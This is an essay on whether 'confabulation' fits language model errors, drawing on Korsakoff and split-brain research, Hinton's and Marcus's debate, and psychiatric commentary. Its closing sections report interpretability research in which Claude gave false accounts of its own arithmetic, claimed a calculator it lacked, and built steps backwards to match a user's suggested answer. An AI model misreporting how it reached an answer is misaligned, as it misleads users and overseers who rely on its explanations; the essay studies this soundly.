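# "Confabulation" as a name for language model errors: Hinton's proposal and the comparison with neuropsychology

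## What confabulation means in neuropsychology

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. For example, a student might ask a chatbot for research on night work and memory and get a reply that lists an article by "Hartwell and Osei (2014)" on delayed recall in hospital nurses, with journal, volume and page numbers. The article doesn't exist. Most people call this a hallucination. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton prefers "confabulation", the clinical word for a false memory or account that a person gives without meaning to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch have argued for the same word from a psychiatric perspective. Whether it fits depends on how a model comes to write a false citation and on what clinicians mean by the word.

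A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic units. Its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between those units, hold what it has learned. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network predicts the next piece of text well. To answer a question, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does not look up real articles unless a developer has connected the model to a search tool. Citations follow a strict pattern, so a surname, a year and a title can each be probable even when no article combines them. Because of the sampling, asking the same question twice may produce two different citations.

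In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice when alone in a quiet room. AI engineers use the word much more loosely, for invented citations, wrong dates, summaries that add details missing from the original document, and sometimes any mistake. An obvious objection to the term is that none of these errors involves seeing or hearing anything.

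Clinicians define confabulation differently. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) starts from Berlyne's 1972 definition, a "falsification of memory" in clear consciousness, associated with an amnesia that has a physical cause. *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2016) defines it more widely, as statements and actions that unintentionally clash with a person's history, background and present or future situation. Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, calls it "honest lying". The two later definitions exclude any intent to deceive, which Berlyne's does not mention. The three also differ on whether confabulation requires amnesia. Anyone who wants to apply the word outside the clinic has to choose among them, because Berlyne's definition rules out computers.

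### Korsakoff syndrome

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in the late 1880s, and the syndrome named after him is still the classic condition in which it occurs. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, defines the syndrome as a disproportionate impairment of memory and learning, relative to other mental functions, in an otherwise alert patient, caused by a deficiency of thiamine (vitamin B1). The deficiency usually follows years of heavy drinking, but starvation, persistent vomiting in pregnancy and cancers of the gut can also cause it. Brain scans typically show shrinkage in the thalami, relay stations deep in the brain, and in the mammillary bodies, two small structures beneath them. The frontal lobes have often shrunk too. The impairment can be highly selective. One of Kopelman's patients, a schoolteacher,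 had an IQ of 129 and a memory score of 69, on scales where 100 is average.

Another patient, C, was a 61-year-old man whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. When asked how long he had been in hospital, C said two days, but it had been about ten weeks. He added that he had been there before on "previous projects", while visiting his brother, and that he had worked with chickens, weighing them and doing "a sort of quality control of the beasts". He said the hospital was on the coast of Essex, when it was in central London, and gave the year as 1976, about 25 years too early. He said his brother had emigrated, although his brother visited him every week. He also said he had been working as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had held that job thirty years earlier.

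C's errors were mostly about his own life. On a standard set of questions, he gave 11 confabulated answers about past episodes, 9 about where and when he was, 7 about personal facts and only 2 about general knowledge. Two healthy people of similar age gave none in the three personal categories but averaged 5 on general knowledge, more than C. *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, a study of 42 patients, reports the same concentration on autobiography. A chatbot's invented citation, by contrast, is an error about public facts.

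### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1987, Kopelman distinguished provoked confabulation, in which patients produce false memories only when asked a question, from spontaneous confabulation, in which they volunteer false memories and may act on them. He was refining a distinction that the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer made in 1901. Kopelman counts C as a case of spontaneous confabulation, although many of C's false statements came in reply to questions.

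Kopelman compared the errors that amnesic patients made on memory tests with those of healthy people tested after a long delay, when their memories had faded too. The errors were alike, according to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*. Kopelman concluded that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a faulty memory, whereas spontaneous confabulation arises when a patient has frontal damage as well as amnesia. He later tied the result to reconstructive memory, the view that people remember by building a plausible account from traces and general knowledge rather than by replaying a stored record. When the trace is weak, more of the account has to come from elsewhere. Similar errors do not prove a shared process, but healthy people can certainly make them, for example when pressed for details of a half-forgotten holiday (Schnider, 2003).

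In a 1996 study, Schnider and colleagues tested whether spontaneous and provoked confabulation differ only in severity. They examined 16 patients with severe amnesia and classed as spontaneous confabulators only the six who had ever acted on a false memory. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words each patient added when recalling a word list. One morning, a 58-year-old woman who had suffered a brain haemorrhage packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to feed her small son, although her children were all adults. She added no false words to the list. A 42-year-old woman with a head injury added 37 but never confabulated in conversation.

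Schnider and colleagues considered provoked and spontaneous confabulation separate disorders. Others still see them as milder and more severe forms of one disorder, and Psychiatric Times describes a neuroimaging study that linked provoked confabulation to the inferior medial frontal lobe, much the same region that other researchers link to spontaneous confabulation. Stray words in a list are also a weak proxy for the stories patients tell when questioned. Still, the distinction is useful here because a chatbot produces a false citation in reply to a request, which is closer to provoked confabulation.

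### Why patients confabulate

The oldest and most intuitive explanation is that patients fill gaps in their memory out of embarrassment. Bonhoeffer wrote of a confabulation of embarrassment, and in 1994 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual still defined confabulation by the filling of gaps. Schnider and colleagues tested this explanation with 30 questions, half of them about things that do not exist ("Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?"). Nobody has a memory of these things, so anyone who answers is filling a gap. On average, healthy people answered 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, amnesic patients who did not confabulate spontaneously answered 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only five spontaneous confabulators. A larger sample might have shown an effect, so the result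 is weak evidence against gap-filling. The individual scores are stronger evidence, because nine of the 15 patients, including two spontaneous confabulators, answered none of the fake questions.

Better evidence comes from the many amnesic patients who do not confabulate. The severity of the amnesia does not predict who will, and in Korsakoff syndrome the confabulation usually fades while the amnesia stays. Schnider adds that patients with no measurable ability to store new memories do not normally confabulate. Some confabulators recognise recently shown pictures and words about as well as healthy people do, so they have stored the information. In the 1996 group, the patients who added more false words to the list also recalled more of the true ones after a delay (a rank correlation of 0.76). On this evidence, provoked confabulation seems to be a side effect of searching hard in a poor memory.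 A memory gap therefore makes a false answer possible, but other processes must produce that answer and fail to reject it.

Moscovitch attributes confabulation to faults in the search for a memory and in monitoring, which means checking a retrieved memory or a planned statement before accepting or saying it. Some questions, such as "Where is Paris?", bring up their answer almost automatically. To answer "When were you last in Paris?", a person has to narrow down the period, try out landmarks, and then check whether what comes to mind fits the question and everything else they know. On this account, confabulation happens when the search turns up faulty material and the check fails.

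Moscovitch's patient HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal damage, had been married for over 30 years but said it had been four months. He also said that he had four children, the eldest aged 32, and laughed: "Not bad for 4 months!" When the interviewer asked how this was possible, HW explained that he and his wife had adopted them. Moscovitch calls the four months a primary confabulation and the adoption a secondary one, which HW produced only to reconcile the first claim with his having four children. Embarrassment or a wish to be coherent might explain the adoption story, but would hardly explain why HW said four months. HW conceded that his story sounded "a little strange" but continued to believe it.

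If monitoring is a general faculty, its failure should affect general knowledge as well as autobiography. Moscovitch therefore gave patients single words and asked them to respond to each with a historical event from before they were born. Given the word "Assassination", one man described a shooting contest between David and Goliath, rifle against slingshot, in which Goliath died by accident. One of the four confabulating patients could not produce an event for any word, and she also confabulated least in daily life. Apparently patients have to retrieve something before they can confabulate.

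The monitoring account has its own difficulty, because some patients who do not confabulate are just as bad as those who do at telling real events from imagined ones. Schnider also found that ordinary tests of planning and self-control do not separate spontaneous confabulators from equally amnesic patients who do not confabulate. He complains that monitoring theories leave unspecified how the brain would judge a memory to be true.

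Schnider proposes one, namely whether the memory belongs to the present. In the experiment behind this proposal, people watched a series of 120 pictures, some of which recurred, and said for each whether they had already seen it in that run. In the first run, a feeling of familiarity was enough to answer correctly. An hour later, the examiner showed the pictures again, with different ones recurring, and asked people to forget the first run. Every picture was now familiar, so people could answer correctly only if they had a sense of when they had seen it. For each run, Schnider and colleagues divided each person's false alarms by their correct detections, then subtracted the first run's figure from the second's. Every spontaneous confabulator who took the test had a larger increase than every other patient and every healthy participant. A later study followed eight patients for up to five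 years, and performance on the second run returned to normal only in those who stopped confabulating.

In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) reports that recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest the sorting takes place 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, before the person has recognised what it shows. If that is right, confabulating patients act on their mistaken beliefs because no doubt arises, rather than because they ignore one.

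This is the best-supported account of spontaneous confabulation, but it does not extend to the provoked kind, since scores on the picture task were not significantly related to false words on the list. Moscovitch also objects that a confused sense of time cannot produce complete inventions. Schnider replies that almost every confabulation, however odd, is found on inquiry to contain pieces of real events.

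Researchers also disagree about where the damage has to be. Schnider reports that every known patient with a localized lesion who acted on false memories had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, or to regions directly connected with it. Dalla Barba and colleagues, who include every kind of confabulation, list more than twenty sites of damage and argue that confabulation requires a hippocampus (the structure that lays down new memories) that still works at least partly. Schnider rejects this, citing patients who confabulated despite extensive hippocampal damage.

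### Asking the same question again

A model that samples its answers may give a different false citation each time. Little research has examined whether patients do the same. Dalla Barba and colleagues asked 13 confabulating patients 165 questions and repeated them about a year later. The total number of confabulations fell from 471 to 396, a difference that could be due to chance. When patients had confabulated on a question the first time, they did so again 44.7% of the time, and the content was consistent in 72.9% of those cases. Roughly a third of the original false answers therefore came back in recognisable form. A Korsakoff patient studied earlier was much more consistent, with corresponding figures of 91% and 78%.

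The most common type of false answer, over a third of the total, was a habit that the patient reported as a particular event. For example, a patient in hospital might say that he went to work yesterday because he used to go to work. Dalla Barba and colleagues say such patients tend to give whatever answer is most probable in the situation, which would explain why they often repeat the same answer. When patients have no relevant habit to draw on, their answers can vary. On repeated tests, one of Moscovitch's patients gave dates between 1940 and 1976 for the start of the Second World War. These findings don't show what a patient would say if someone asked the same question twenty times in an afternoon, which is the usual way to test a model.

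### The chicken claw and the snow scene

Discussions of confabulation often include a second kind of case, unrelated to amnesia. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this division to test how one hemisphere would respond to a question about a choice made by the other.

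A patient saw two pictures at once, a chicken claw shown to his left hemisphere and a snow scene shown to his right. He then chose a related picture with each hand from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken, to go with the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, to go with the snow. He was then asked why he had picked those two. The speaking left hemisphere could see the shovel but had no access to the snow scene, so the honest answer would have been "I don't know". According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, the patient began, "Oh, that's simple", matched the claw with the chicken, and said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. Gazzaniga called the left-hemisphere process that invents such reasons the "interpreter", and *Creative brains* describes it as a system that cannot tolerate uncertainty.

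The hemispheres may be less completely separated than the story implies. *Visual integration across fixation* cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can verbally report that something has appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field. But a patient could do this without knowing that the picture showed snow, so the standard reading of the experiment probably still holds.

What the patient got wrong was the reason for his own action, moments after he had acted. C and HW got their pasts wrong. An invented citation is not quite either of these, though a model's account of how it found the citation would be closer to the shovel. A comparison with language models should therefore say which human case it has in mind, and can check it against five features:

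- Missing information. The speaker lacks, or cannot reach, the fact or reason that a true answer needs.
- Plausible filling. Habits, fragments of real events or general knowledge take its place. HW's adopted children show how loosely "plausible" sometimes applies.
- No intent to deceive. Recent clinical definitions usually require this, though Psychiatric Times also records an older description of confabulation as an extreme form of lying.
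- No awareness of error. The speaker takes the answer to be true, and may hold on to it when someone points out the problem.
- Failed monitoring. A check that would normally stop the answer does not. Here the split-brain patient is a doubtful case, because the chicken coop fitted everything his left hemisphere knew.

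## Hinton's argument from human memory

Geoffrey Hinton, who studied experimental psychology before he worked on neural networks, compares language models with healthy people rather than with patients. He has done so since at least May 2023, when he told MIT Technology Review that people always confabulate and that the models do something similar. That November he explained his choice of word in Joshua Rothman's New Yorker profile, which Chip Scanlan has reprinted with annotations. Hinton said that a hallucination involves apparent sensory input and added, "But just making stuff up—that's confabulation." At about the same time he used the word against the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks. Marcus infers in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* that the remark comes from a talk in Toronto in October 2023. Hinton also discussed confabulation with Jay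 McClelland, a psychologist he has known since the late 1970s, in the Stanford Psychology Podcast's *Geoff Hinton & Jay McClelland* (2025).

Hinton set out the argument at more length on StarTalk, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast. The Singju Post (2026) has a transcript dated 28 February 2026. When Hinton says that the errors of language models should be called confabulations, the co-host Chuck Nice jokes, "Better known as lies". The joke reverses the word's meaning. According to a lecture in the University of Cape Town's *What is a Mind*, people use the word to distinguish such statements from lies.

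The StarTalk argument has five steps:

1. People do not keep memories as files. Events change the strengths of the connections between their brain cells.
2. To remember something, a person uses those connections to construct a plausible version of it.
3. Some details come out wrong, and the person may be as confident of these as of the correct ones.
4. Chatbots do not store events or strings of words either. They construct answers from their weights.
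5. Their false answers are therefore the same kind of error that people make, and should have the same name.

The first step comes from a theory Hinton helped to build. In the 1980s he, McClelland and David Rumelhart proposed that the brain represents a thing by a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that similar things have overlapping patterns. McClelland explains in *Memory as a Constructive Process* that, on this theory, each experience adjusts connections that many other experiences have also adjusted. No separate record of the experience exists, and remembering it always draws on the others too. He adds that not everyone accepts the theory and that it still has many gaps.

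The second step has older and more direct support. In a study published in 1932, Frederic Bartlett asked educated people at Cambridge to read a Native North American story and recall it later. They left out many details and changed others, apparently to fit their own culture. When the same person recalled the story repeatedly, it gradually settled into a fixed form, sometimes quite different from the original. People therefore reconstruct what they remember, whether or not McClelland is right about how the brain stores it.

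The fourth step leaves out part of McClelland's theory, which gives the brain two learning systems. One, in the outer layer of the brain, learns gradually from many experiences, and the other, in the medial temporal lobes, learns fast. The patient HM lost most of the fast system to surgery. He kept his general knowledge but could not remember someone who had left the room a few minutes earlier. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so apart from the text of the current conversation it has only something like the slow system. In that respect it is more like HM than like a healthy person. But Schnider observed that patients with so complete a loss do not normally confabulate, which fits the comparison poorly.

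### John Dean and the tapes

Hinton's favourite example is John Dean, White House counsel to President Richard Nixon. He used it with Rothman in 2023 and again on StarTalk. In June 1973 Dean testified to the Senate committee investigating Watergate, the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices and the attempt by Nixon's staff to cover it up. His opening statement ran to 245 pages and described dozens of meetings. Dean did not know that Nixon had taped conversations in the Oval Office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's accounts of two meetings with the published transcripts.

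The first took place on 15 September 1972. A grand jury had just indicted the five burglars and two minor organisers, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody more senior. Dean had been in charge of containing the investigation and expected praise for it.

| Dean's testimony | The transcript |
|---|---|
| Nixon asked Dean to sit down. | No such words appear, though Nixon may have gestured. |
| Nixon began by saying that Dean had done a good job. | The praise came much later, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", a phrase Dean did not recall. |
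| Nixon was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. | Nixon did not mention Liddy in this part of the meeting. |
| Dean warned that the cover-up might unravel. | Dean predicted that nothing would "come crashing down" by election day. |
| Nixon said that J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, had told him about the bugging of his 1968 campaign. | Nixon brought up the bugging, but it was Dean who mentioned Hoover. |

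Neisser concluded that Dean's account of the opening was wrong in its gist as well as its wording. But Nixon did know about the cover-up and want it to succeed, and his most senior aides later went to prison for what Dean said they had done. Neisser argued that Dean had picked up what was common to many conversations and remembered it as a single scene. He called such memories "repisodic", because what feels like one episode represents a series of repeated events.

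The second meeting, on 21 March 1973, shows how much repetition matters. Dean accurately recounted the first hour, most of which he had spent delivering a report he had prepared in advance. He forgot almost everything that happened after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, joined them. Nixon said several times that day that he could raise a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered this but placed it at a meeting eight days earlier, and testified that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon leaning over to Haldeman to say it. The transcript of the earlier meeting contains no such remark.

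Hinton told Rothman that Dean had the details wrong but that "the gist of it was all right". Neisser found that the gist was not right for the September meeting. Hinton gave a better version later on StarTalk, where he said that Dean conveyed the truth of the cover-up but attributed statements to the wrong people. He added that Dean "wasn't fibbing". Neisser mostly agrees, though he suspects that Dean may have misreported his own optimism on purpose.

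Dean's vivid memory of the wrong day supports Hinton's third step, about confidence. The cross-examination partly counts against it. When Senator Howard Baker asked whether Nixon had actually said that nobody in the White House had been indicted, Dean said he couldn't recall, so he apparently had some sense of which parts of his story were weak. Under further questioning he became more definite, and insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that isn't in the transcript. Hinton says only that people *may* be no more confident of the right details than of the wrong ones, which is compatible with both replies.

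One witness can show that a healthy person's memory may work like this, but not how often it does. Neisser guessed that reconstruction played a larger part than usual in Dean's testimony, because Dean was ambitious and self-centred and the stakes were high.

The example applies only partly to a chatbot. The invented article by "Hartwell and Osei" may be typical of real articles in its subject, format and even findings, much as Dean's account described a typical conversation with Nixon. But the senators wanted to know whether there had been a cover-up, and they could learn that from a composite scene. A student who asks for a citation can't use a typical article that doesn't exist, because the student needs a particular real one.

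### Marcus and the pet chicken

Marcus had described language models as producing pastiche, a kind of glorified cut and paste. Hinton argued that the models store weights rather than text, so Marcus was "just kind of making up" how they work. He joked that Marcus was himself an example of a person confabulating. Marcus responded with several objections, three of which concern the choice of the word "confabulation".

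One objection is that the same error can have many different causes. Marcus denies that the mechanism behind a model's false answers is the one that makes him forget where he put his car keys. This is surely right in general, and similar errors alone would not establish Hinton's conclusion. However, Hinton starts from how people and models store what they know, and only then turns to their errors. He also admits that the similarity has limits. On StarTalk he said that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to decide which connections to strengthen. In 1986 he and two co-authors wrote that backpropagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks, was not a plausible model of learning in brains. His argument is therefore about storage and recall, not learning.

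A difference in mechanism also doesn't settle what to call the errors. Clinicians already use "confabulation" for false statements with different causes, including those of amnesic patients and of the split-brain patient who explained the shovel.

Marcus also argues that people rarely make things up wholesale. His example is Henrietta, a pet chicken that ChatGPT falsely said he owned. He says he has never met a person who would invent one except as a joke. Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI's moral and technical shortcomings* reports that a user named Tim Spalding had asked ChatGPT for a biography of Marcus that mentioned his pet, which implied that he had one.

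Leading questions and misleading information affect people too. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that misleading AI summaries of a video reduced eyewitnesses' accuracy from 84% to 45%. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, describes research in which people confidently remembered events that never happened. These results only partly support Hinton, because a misleading summary supplies the false content, whereas Spalding's request supplied only the pet, and ChatGPT added the species and the name. Schnider and colleagues' questions about things that do not exist are a closer comparison, and healthy people answered hardly any of them.

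Marcus is right on this point about healthy people, but he makes an exception only for hallucinations in disorders such as schizophrenia. He overlooks patients who confabulate, such as HW, whose story of the adopted children is closely comparable to the story of Henrietta the chicken. The Henrietta example therefore counts against Hinton's comparison with everyday memory, but it may support the clinical term "confabulation".

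Marcus's own guess about where Henrietta came from also supports Hinton's argument. An illustrator named Gary Oswalt worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and Marcus suggests that ChatGPT may have confused the two Garys. McClelland compares remembering to rebuilding a dinosaur from bones that may belong to more than one animal, with general knowledge of dinosaurs filling the gaps. If Marcus's guess is correct, ChatGPT produced Henrietta in a similar way, by combining details about two different people.

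### Do models store text?

Marcus's third objection is to Hinton's claim that language models are "not storing any text". The New York Times, which sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, gave about a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages of its articles from short prompts. Researchers call this memorization. Marcus cites a November 2023 paper that found that the usual methods of training models to behave well do not eliminate it.

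A more striking example came in 2025, when A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book. They also found that the largest models had not memorized most of the books they tested, in whole or in part. Still, if Hinton means that a model cannot contain a text in recoverable form, he is wrong.

He probably means something narrower. The weights contain no readable page of Harry Potter, and a model that recites the book still produces it piece by piece, as it does any other text. Marcus accepts this much, and says he never claimed that networks literally store their input. People can also recite poems and prayers word for word, and nobody takes this as evidence that the brain stores exact copies. Dean came closest to verbatim recall with his warning about a "cancer" on the presidency, a line he had prepared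 beforehand and returned to later in the meeting. Passages from a famous book are probably repeated in a similar way during training, because other documents quote them so often.

Memorization is compatible with the idea that models construct their answers, but it shows that construction can be extremely accurate. The claim that models don't store text therefore poorly explains why they make errors. Memorization is also irrelevant to many false answers, such as invented citations, where there was no article for the model to memorize.

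### A wider sense of the word

On StarTalk, Hinton said that psychologists have studied confabulation in people since at least the 1930s. He is probably thinking of Bartlett, since Korsakoff had already described confabulation in patients in the 1880s. Hinton also says that "people confabulate all the time", and often uses the example of a successful lawyer. He is describing reconstructive memory, which everyone has, whereas clinicians use "confabulation" much more narrowly. Kopelman found that healthy people make errors similar to patients' once their memories have faded. This supports a link between ordinary memory and provoked confabulation, but not spontaneous confabulation.

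The wider sense of "confabulation" has an advantage over "hallucination", which suggests that a false answer comes from a separate malfunction. Hinton told Rothman that "Telling the truth is just making it up correctly." A model likewise produces real and invented citations by the same process, so engineers cannot simply remove a faulty part. The memory researcher Ciara Greene makes a related point about people in *Ciara Greene on the quirks and complexities of human episodic memory*, an interview with Middlebrooks (2025). She thinks many of our memory problems come from wrong expectations of what memory can do.

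Baker's hard questioning did not expose most of Dean's errors, and Neisser thought it may even have made Dean more credible. Only the tapes showed what Nixon had said. Similarly, a student who doubts a chatbot's citation would do better to search a library catalogue than to ask the chatbot whether it is sure.

The drawback of Hinton's usage is that the word no longer identifies errors. If remembering is always confabulating, a model that correctly cites a real article has also confabulated. A doctor who writes that a patient confabulates is reporting that something has gone wrong, and on Moscovitch's account this includes a failure of the check that should have stopped the false memory. Hinton's usage leaves that check out. It can also make invented citations seem more ordinary than they are, since most healthy people, asked for an article they have never read, would say that they don't know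 one.

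## The psychiatrists' argument and the limits of the comparison

Hinton compares chatbots with healthy people, but another argument for "confabulation" starts from psychiatric illness. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023), a short opinion article, argues that hallucinating requires sensory experience, which language models don't have. In confabulation, a person mistakenly reconstructs information, influenced by knowledge, expectations and context, and doesn't recognise the errors. Models build their answers from patterns in very large datasets, so Smith and colleagues think "confabulation" describes them accurately.

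They add that false answers probably come from the random element in a model's output. This is the weakest step in their argument, because randomness explains why a model's answers vary but not why they are false. A program that always chose the most probable next word could still invent a citation.

In a table comparing the two words, Smith and colleagues concede that "hallucination" is widely understood and captures the way models create content. The only drawbacks they list for "confabulation" are that fewer people understand it and that it is less evocative. They also count it as an advantage that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness or subjective experience, but this claim is more doubtful.

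The objection to "hallucination" holds for chatbots but is less clear-cut for other programs. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, which sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or the speaker is unclear. De Boer and colleagues think "hallucination" suits these errors better, because Whisper at least has a sound to misinterpret, although it doesn't hear in the human sense. Smith and colleagues would presumably have to reject the word here too, since they object to it for implying experience, and "confabulation" should be judged by the same standard.

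### Does "confabulation" imply a mind?

Smith and colleagues' table defines confabulation as producing "a false memory that is not intended to deceive". A false memory seems to need someone to remember it. A language model meets the other conditions, no intent to deceive and no recognition of the error, but so does a broken thermometer. These conditions tell us something about a patient only because a person could have lied or noticed the mistake. Smith and colleagues foresee the charge of anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to things that lack them). They reply that they don't credit models with empathy or a desire for power, and that more precise metaphors make the technology clearer. This reply doesn't address the objection that a false memory needs someone to remember it.

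Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the metaphor altogether. They use a theory on which a metaphor succeeds if understanding one thing helps people understand another. It can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can say which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, or because the thing used to explain the other is itself unclear. They argue that "confabulation" is unclear, since researchers use it for false memories, for a way of talking and for badly supported beliefs. They then consider restricting the word to memory and adopt the philosopher Sarah Robins's definition, on which what a person seems to remember is related to nothing in their past except by coincidence. A chatbot has no personal past to remember, so it cannot confabulate in this sense.

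That definition is too strict even for clinical cases. Dalla Barba and colleagues' patients most often reported an old habit as a recent event, and Schnider finds pieces of real events in almost every confabulation. Many of these patients would not be confabulating by Robins's standard. Pantsar and Fabry also argue that people confabulate to make sense of themselves and of events that matter to them. This may be true of HW's story about adopting his children, but it hardly explains why a patient would add 37 false words to a list. The complaint about unclear meaning is fairer, though writers can address it by saying which sense they mean.

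It is harder for defenders of "confabulation" to say what the word adds to plain terms such as "inaccurate" or "wrong", which Pantsar and Fabry prefer. De Boer and colleagues suggest one answer. They say that a model repeating an error from its training data is misinformed rather than confabulating. "Confabulation" then covers only false answers that the model has put together itself, while "wrong" covers both kinds. The distinction is useful because correcting the training data would help with repeated errors but not necessarily with invented ones. However, the word "invented" would make the same distinction without borrowing a term from psychiatry. In the abstract of their paper's published version, Pantsar and Fabry criticise only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting", and they give no reason for leaving out "confabulating".

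De Boer and colleagues keep the word "confabulation" but limit what it implies. They find similar behaviour in patients and models, which both fill gaps with coherent material and can both be misled by leading questions. A model asked to explain why vaccines cause autism, for example, may accept the false premise. But they consider the mechanisms "fundamentally different", because language models have no memory of personal events, no conscious sense of self and no executive control (the ability to supervise one's own thinking).

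Some of their parallels are loose even as descriptions of behaviour. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people and models may both answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. People who make this mistake often know the story well, so they are not filling a gap in memory. De Boer and colleagues also propose a deeper similarity, which is that brains and models both make predictions under uncertainty. But weather forecasting does this too, and its errors are not called confabulations. Their overall judgement still challenges Hinton, because they think the errors of current models often resemble those of patients more than everyday human mistakes.

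In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal NEJM AI, Vannacci (2026) calls "confabulation" a "better-calibrated" borrowing than "hallucination" and proposes separating ordinary from delusional confabulation in clinical settings. This comparative claim is more modest than Smith and colleagues' claim of accuracy, and easier to defend. Nobody knows how to look for an experience inside a neural network, but researchers can look for a process that produces an answer and a check that fails to stop it, both of which Moscovitch's account of confabulation requires.

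### The left hemisphere on its own

Smith and colleagues also use the word "confabulation" to support a claim about the brain. When the right hemisphere is damaged, they say, the left one dominates and tends to be literal, focused on detail and too optimistic about itself. They compare language models to a left hemisphere in this state, because a model can absorb more information than any person and still state falsehoods confidently. In this comparison, a doctor who reviews a model's output acts as the right hemisphere by supplying context and judgement. They expect that groups of specialised models, connected somewhat like regions of the brain, will eventually supply some of that context and judgement.

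The evidence for this picture is thin. The article cites one chapter of *The Matter with Things*, by the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, for its account of the two hemispheres, and no split-brain experiments. Smith and colleagues first say that confabulating patients are often unaware of their deficits, and that such unawareness is common after strokes on the right side of the brain. They later say that confabulation is often associated with damage on the right. The second statement doesn't follow from the first, because a patient can be unaware of a paralysed arm without inventing memories. Korsakoff syndrome also damages structures on both sides of the brain. The split-brain patient's right hemisphere was working, and his left hemisphere lacked information rather than supervision.

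De Boer and colleagues repeat the hemisphere claim, but they cite Smith and colleagues for it, so they add no independent support.

This doesn't count against human review, because a doctor can compare a model's answer with the patient's records or look up the article it cites. Neither half of a brain can do that for the other. The reviewer is more like the nurse who meets a patient who thinks she has to leave to feed her small son, and who knows that the patient's children are adults.

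### How Claude explained its addition

A closer parallel with the split-brain patient comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2025, its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model, added 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 5". They found two main routes running side by side. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out only its last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Claude combined the two results and answered 95.

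When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found Claude using a different one. They think Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people were mostly describing their own methods.

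Claude's explanation of its sum resembles the patient's story about the chicken coop. In both cases, one process produced a correct response, and another drew on general knowledge to produce a plausible but false reason for it. The main difference is that the patient's surgery explains why his left hemisphere could not report the real cause. The researchers showed that Claude's explanation did not match its computation, but not that Claude was unable to access the information.

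The explanations are not always false. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote steps that matched what the researchers saw inside the network. Another problem involved the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not work out directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. They called this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech without regard for the truth. When the user suggested a final answer in another version of the problem, Claude worked backwards to find an intermediate result that would lead to it, but presented the steps as an ordinary calculation. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to match.

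These are a few hand-picked cases from one model, and the researchers say their method reveals only part of what happens inside it. They are still better evidence for the comparison than the hemisphere picture, because the researchers could check the explanation against the process it was supposed to describe. Gazzaniga and LeDoux could check the split-brain patient's explanation in the same way because they had chosen the pictures.

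### Familiar names

The same Anthropic research bears on whether a model, like a confabulating patient, fails to recognise its errors. When the researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, it did not know the name, apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. When they set up the same model to continue a text outside the format of a conversation, it completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball".

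In conversation, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default. The name of someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activated other features that suppressed them and let Claude answer. The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport. When they weakened those features for Jordan, Claude sometimes gave a word that suggested uncertainty.

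Claude also made a mistake that looks like an invented citation. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Claude had recognised Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

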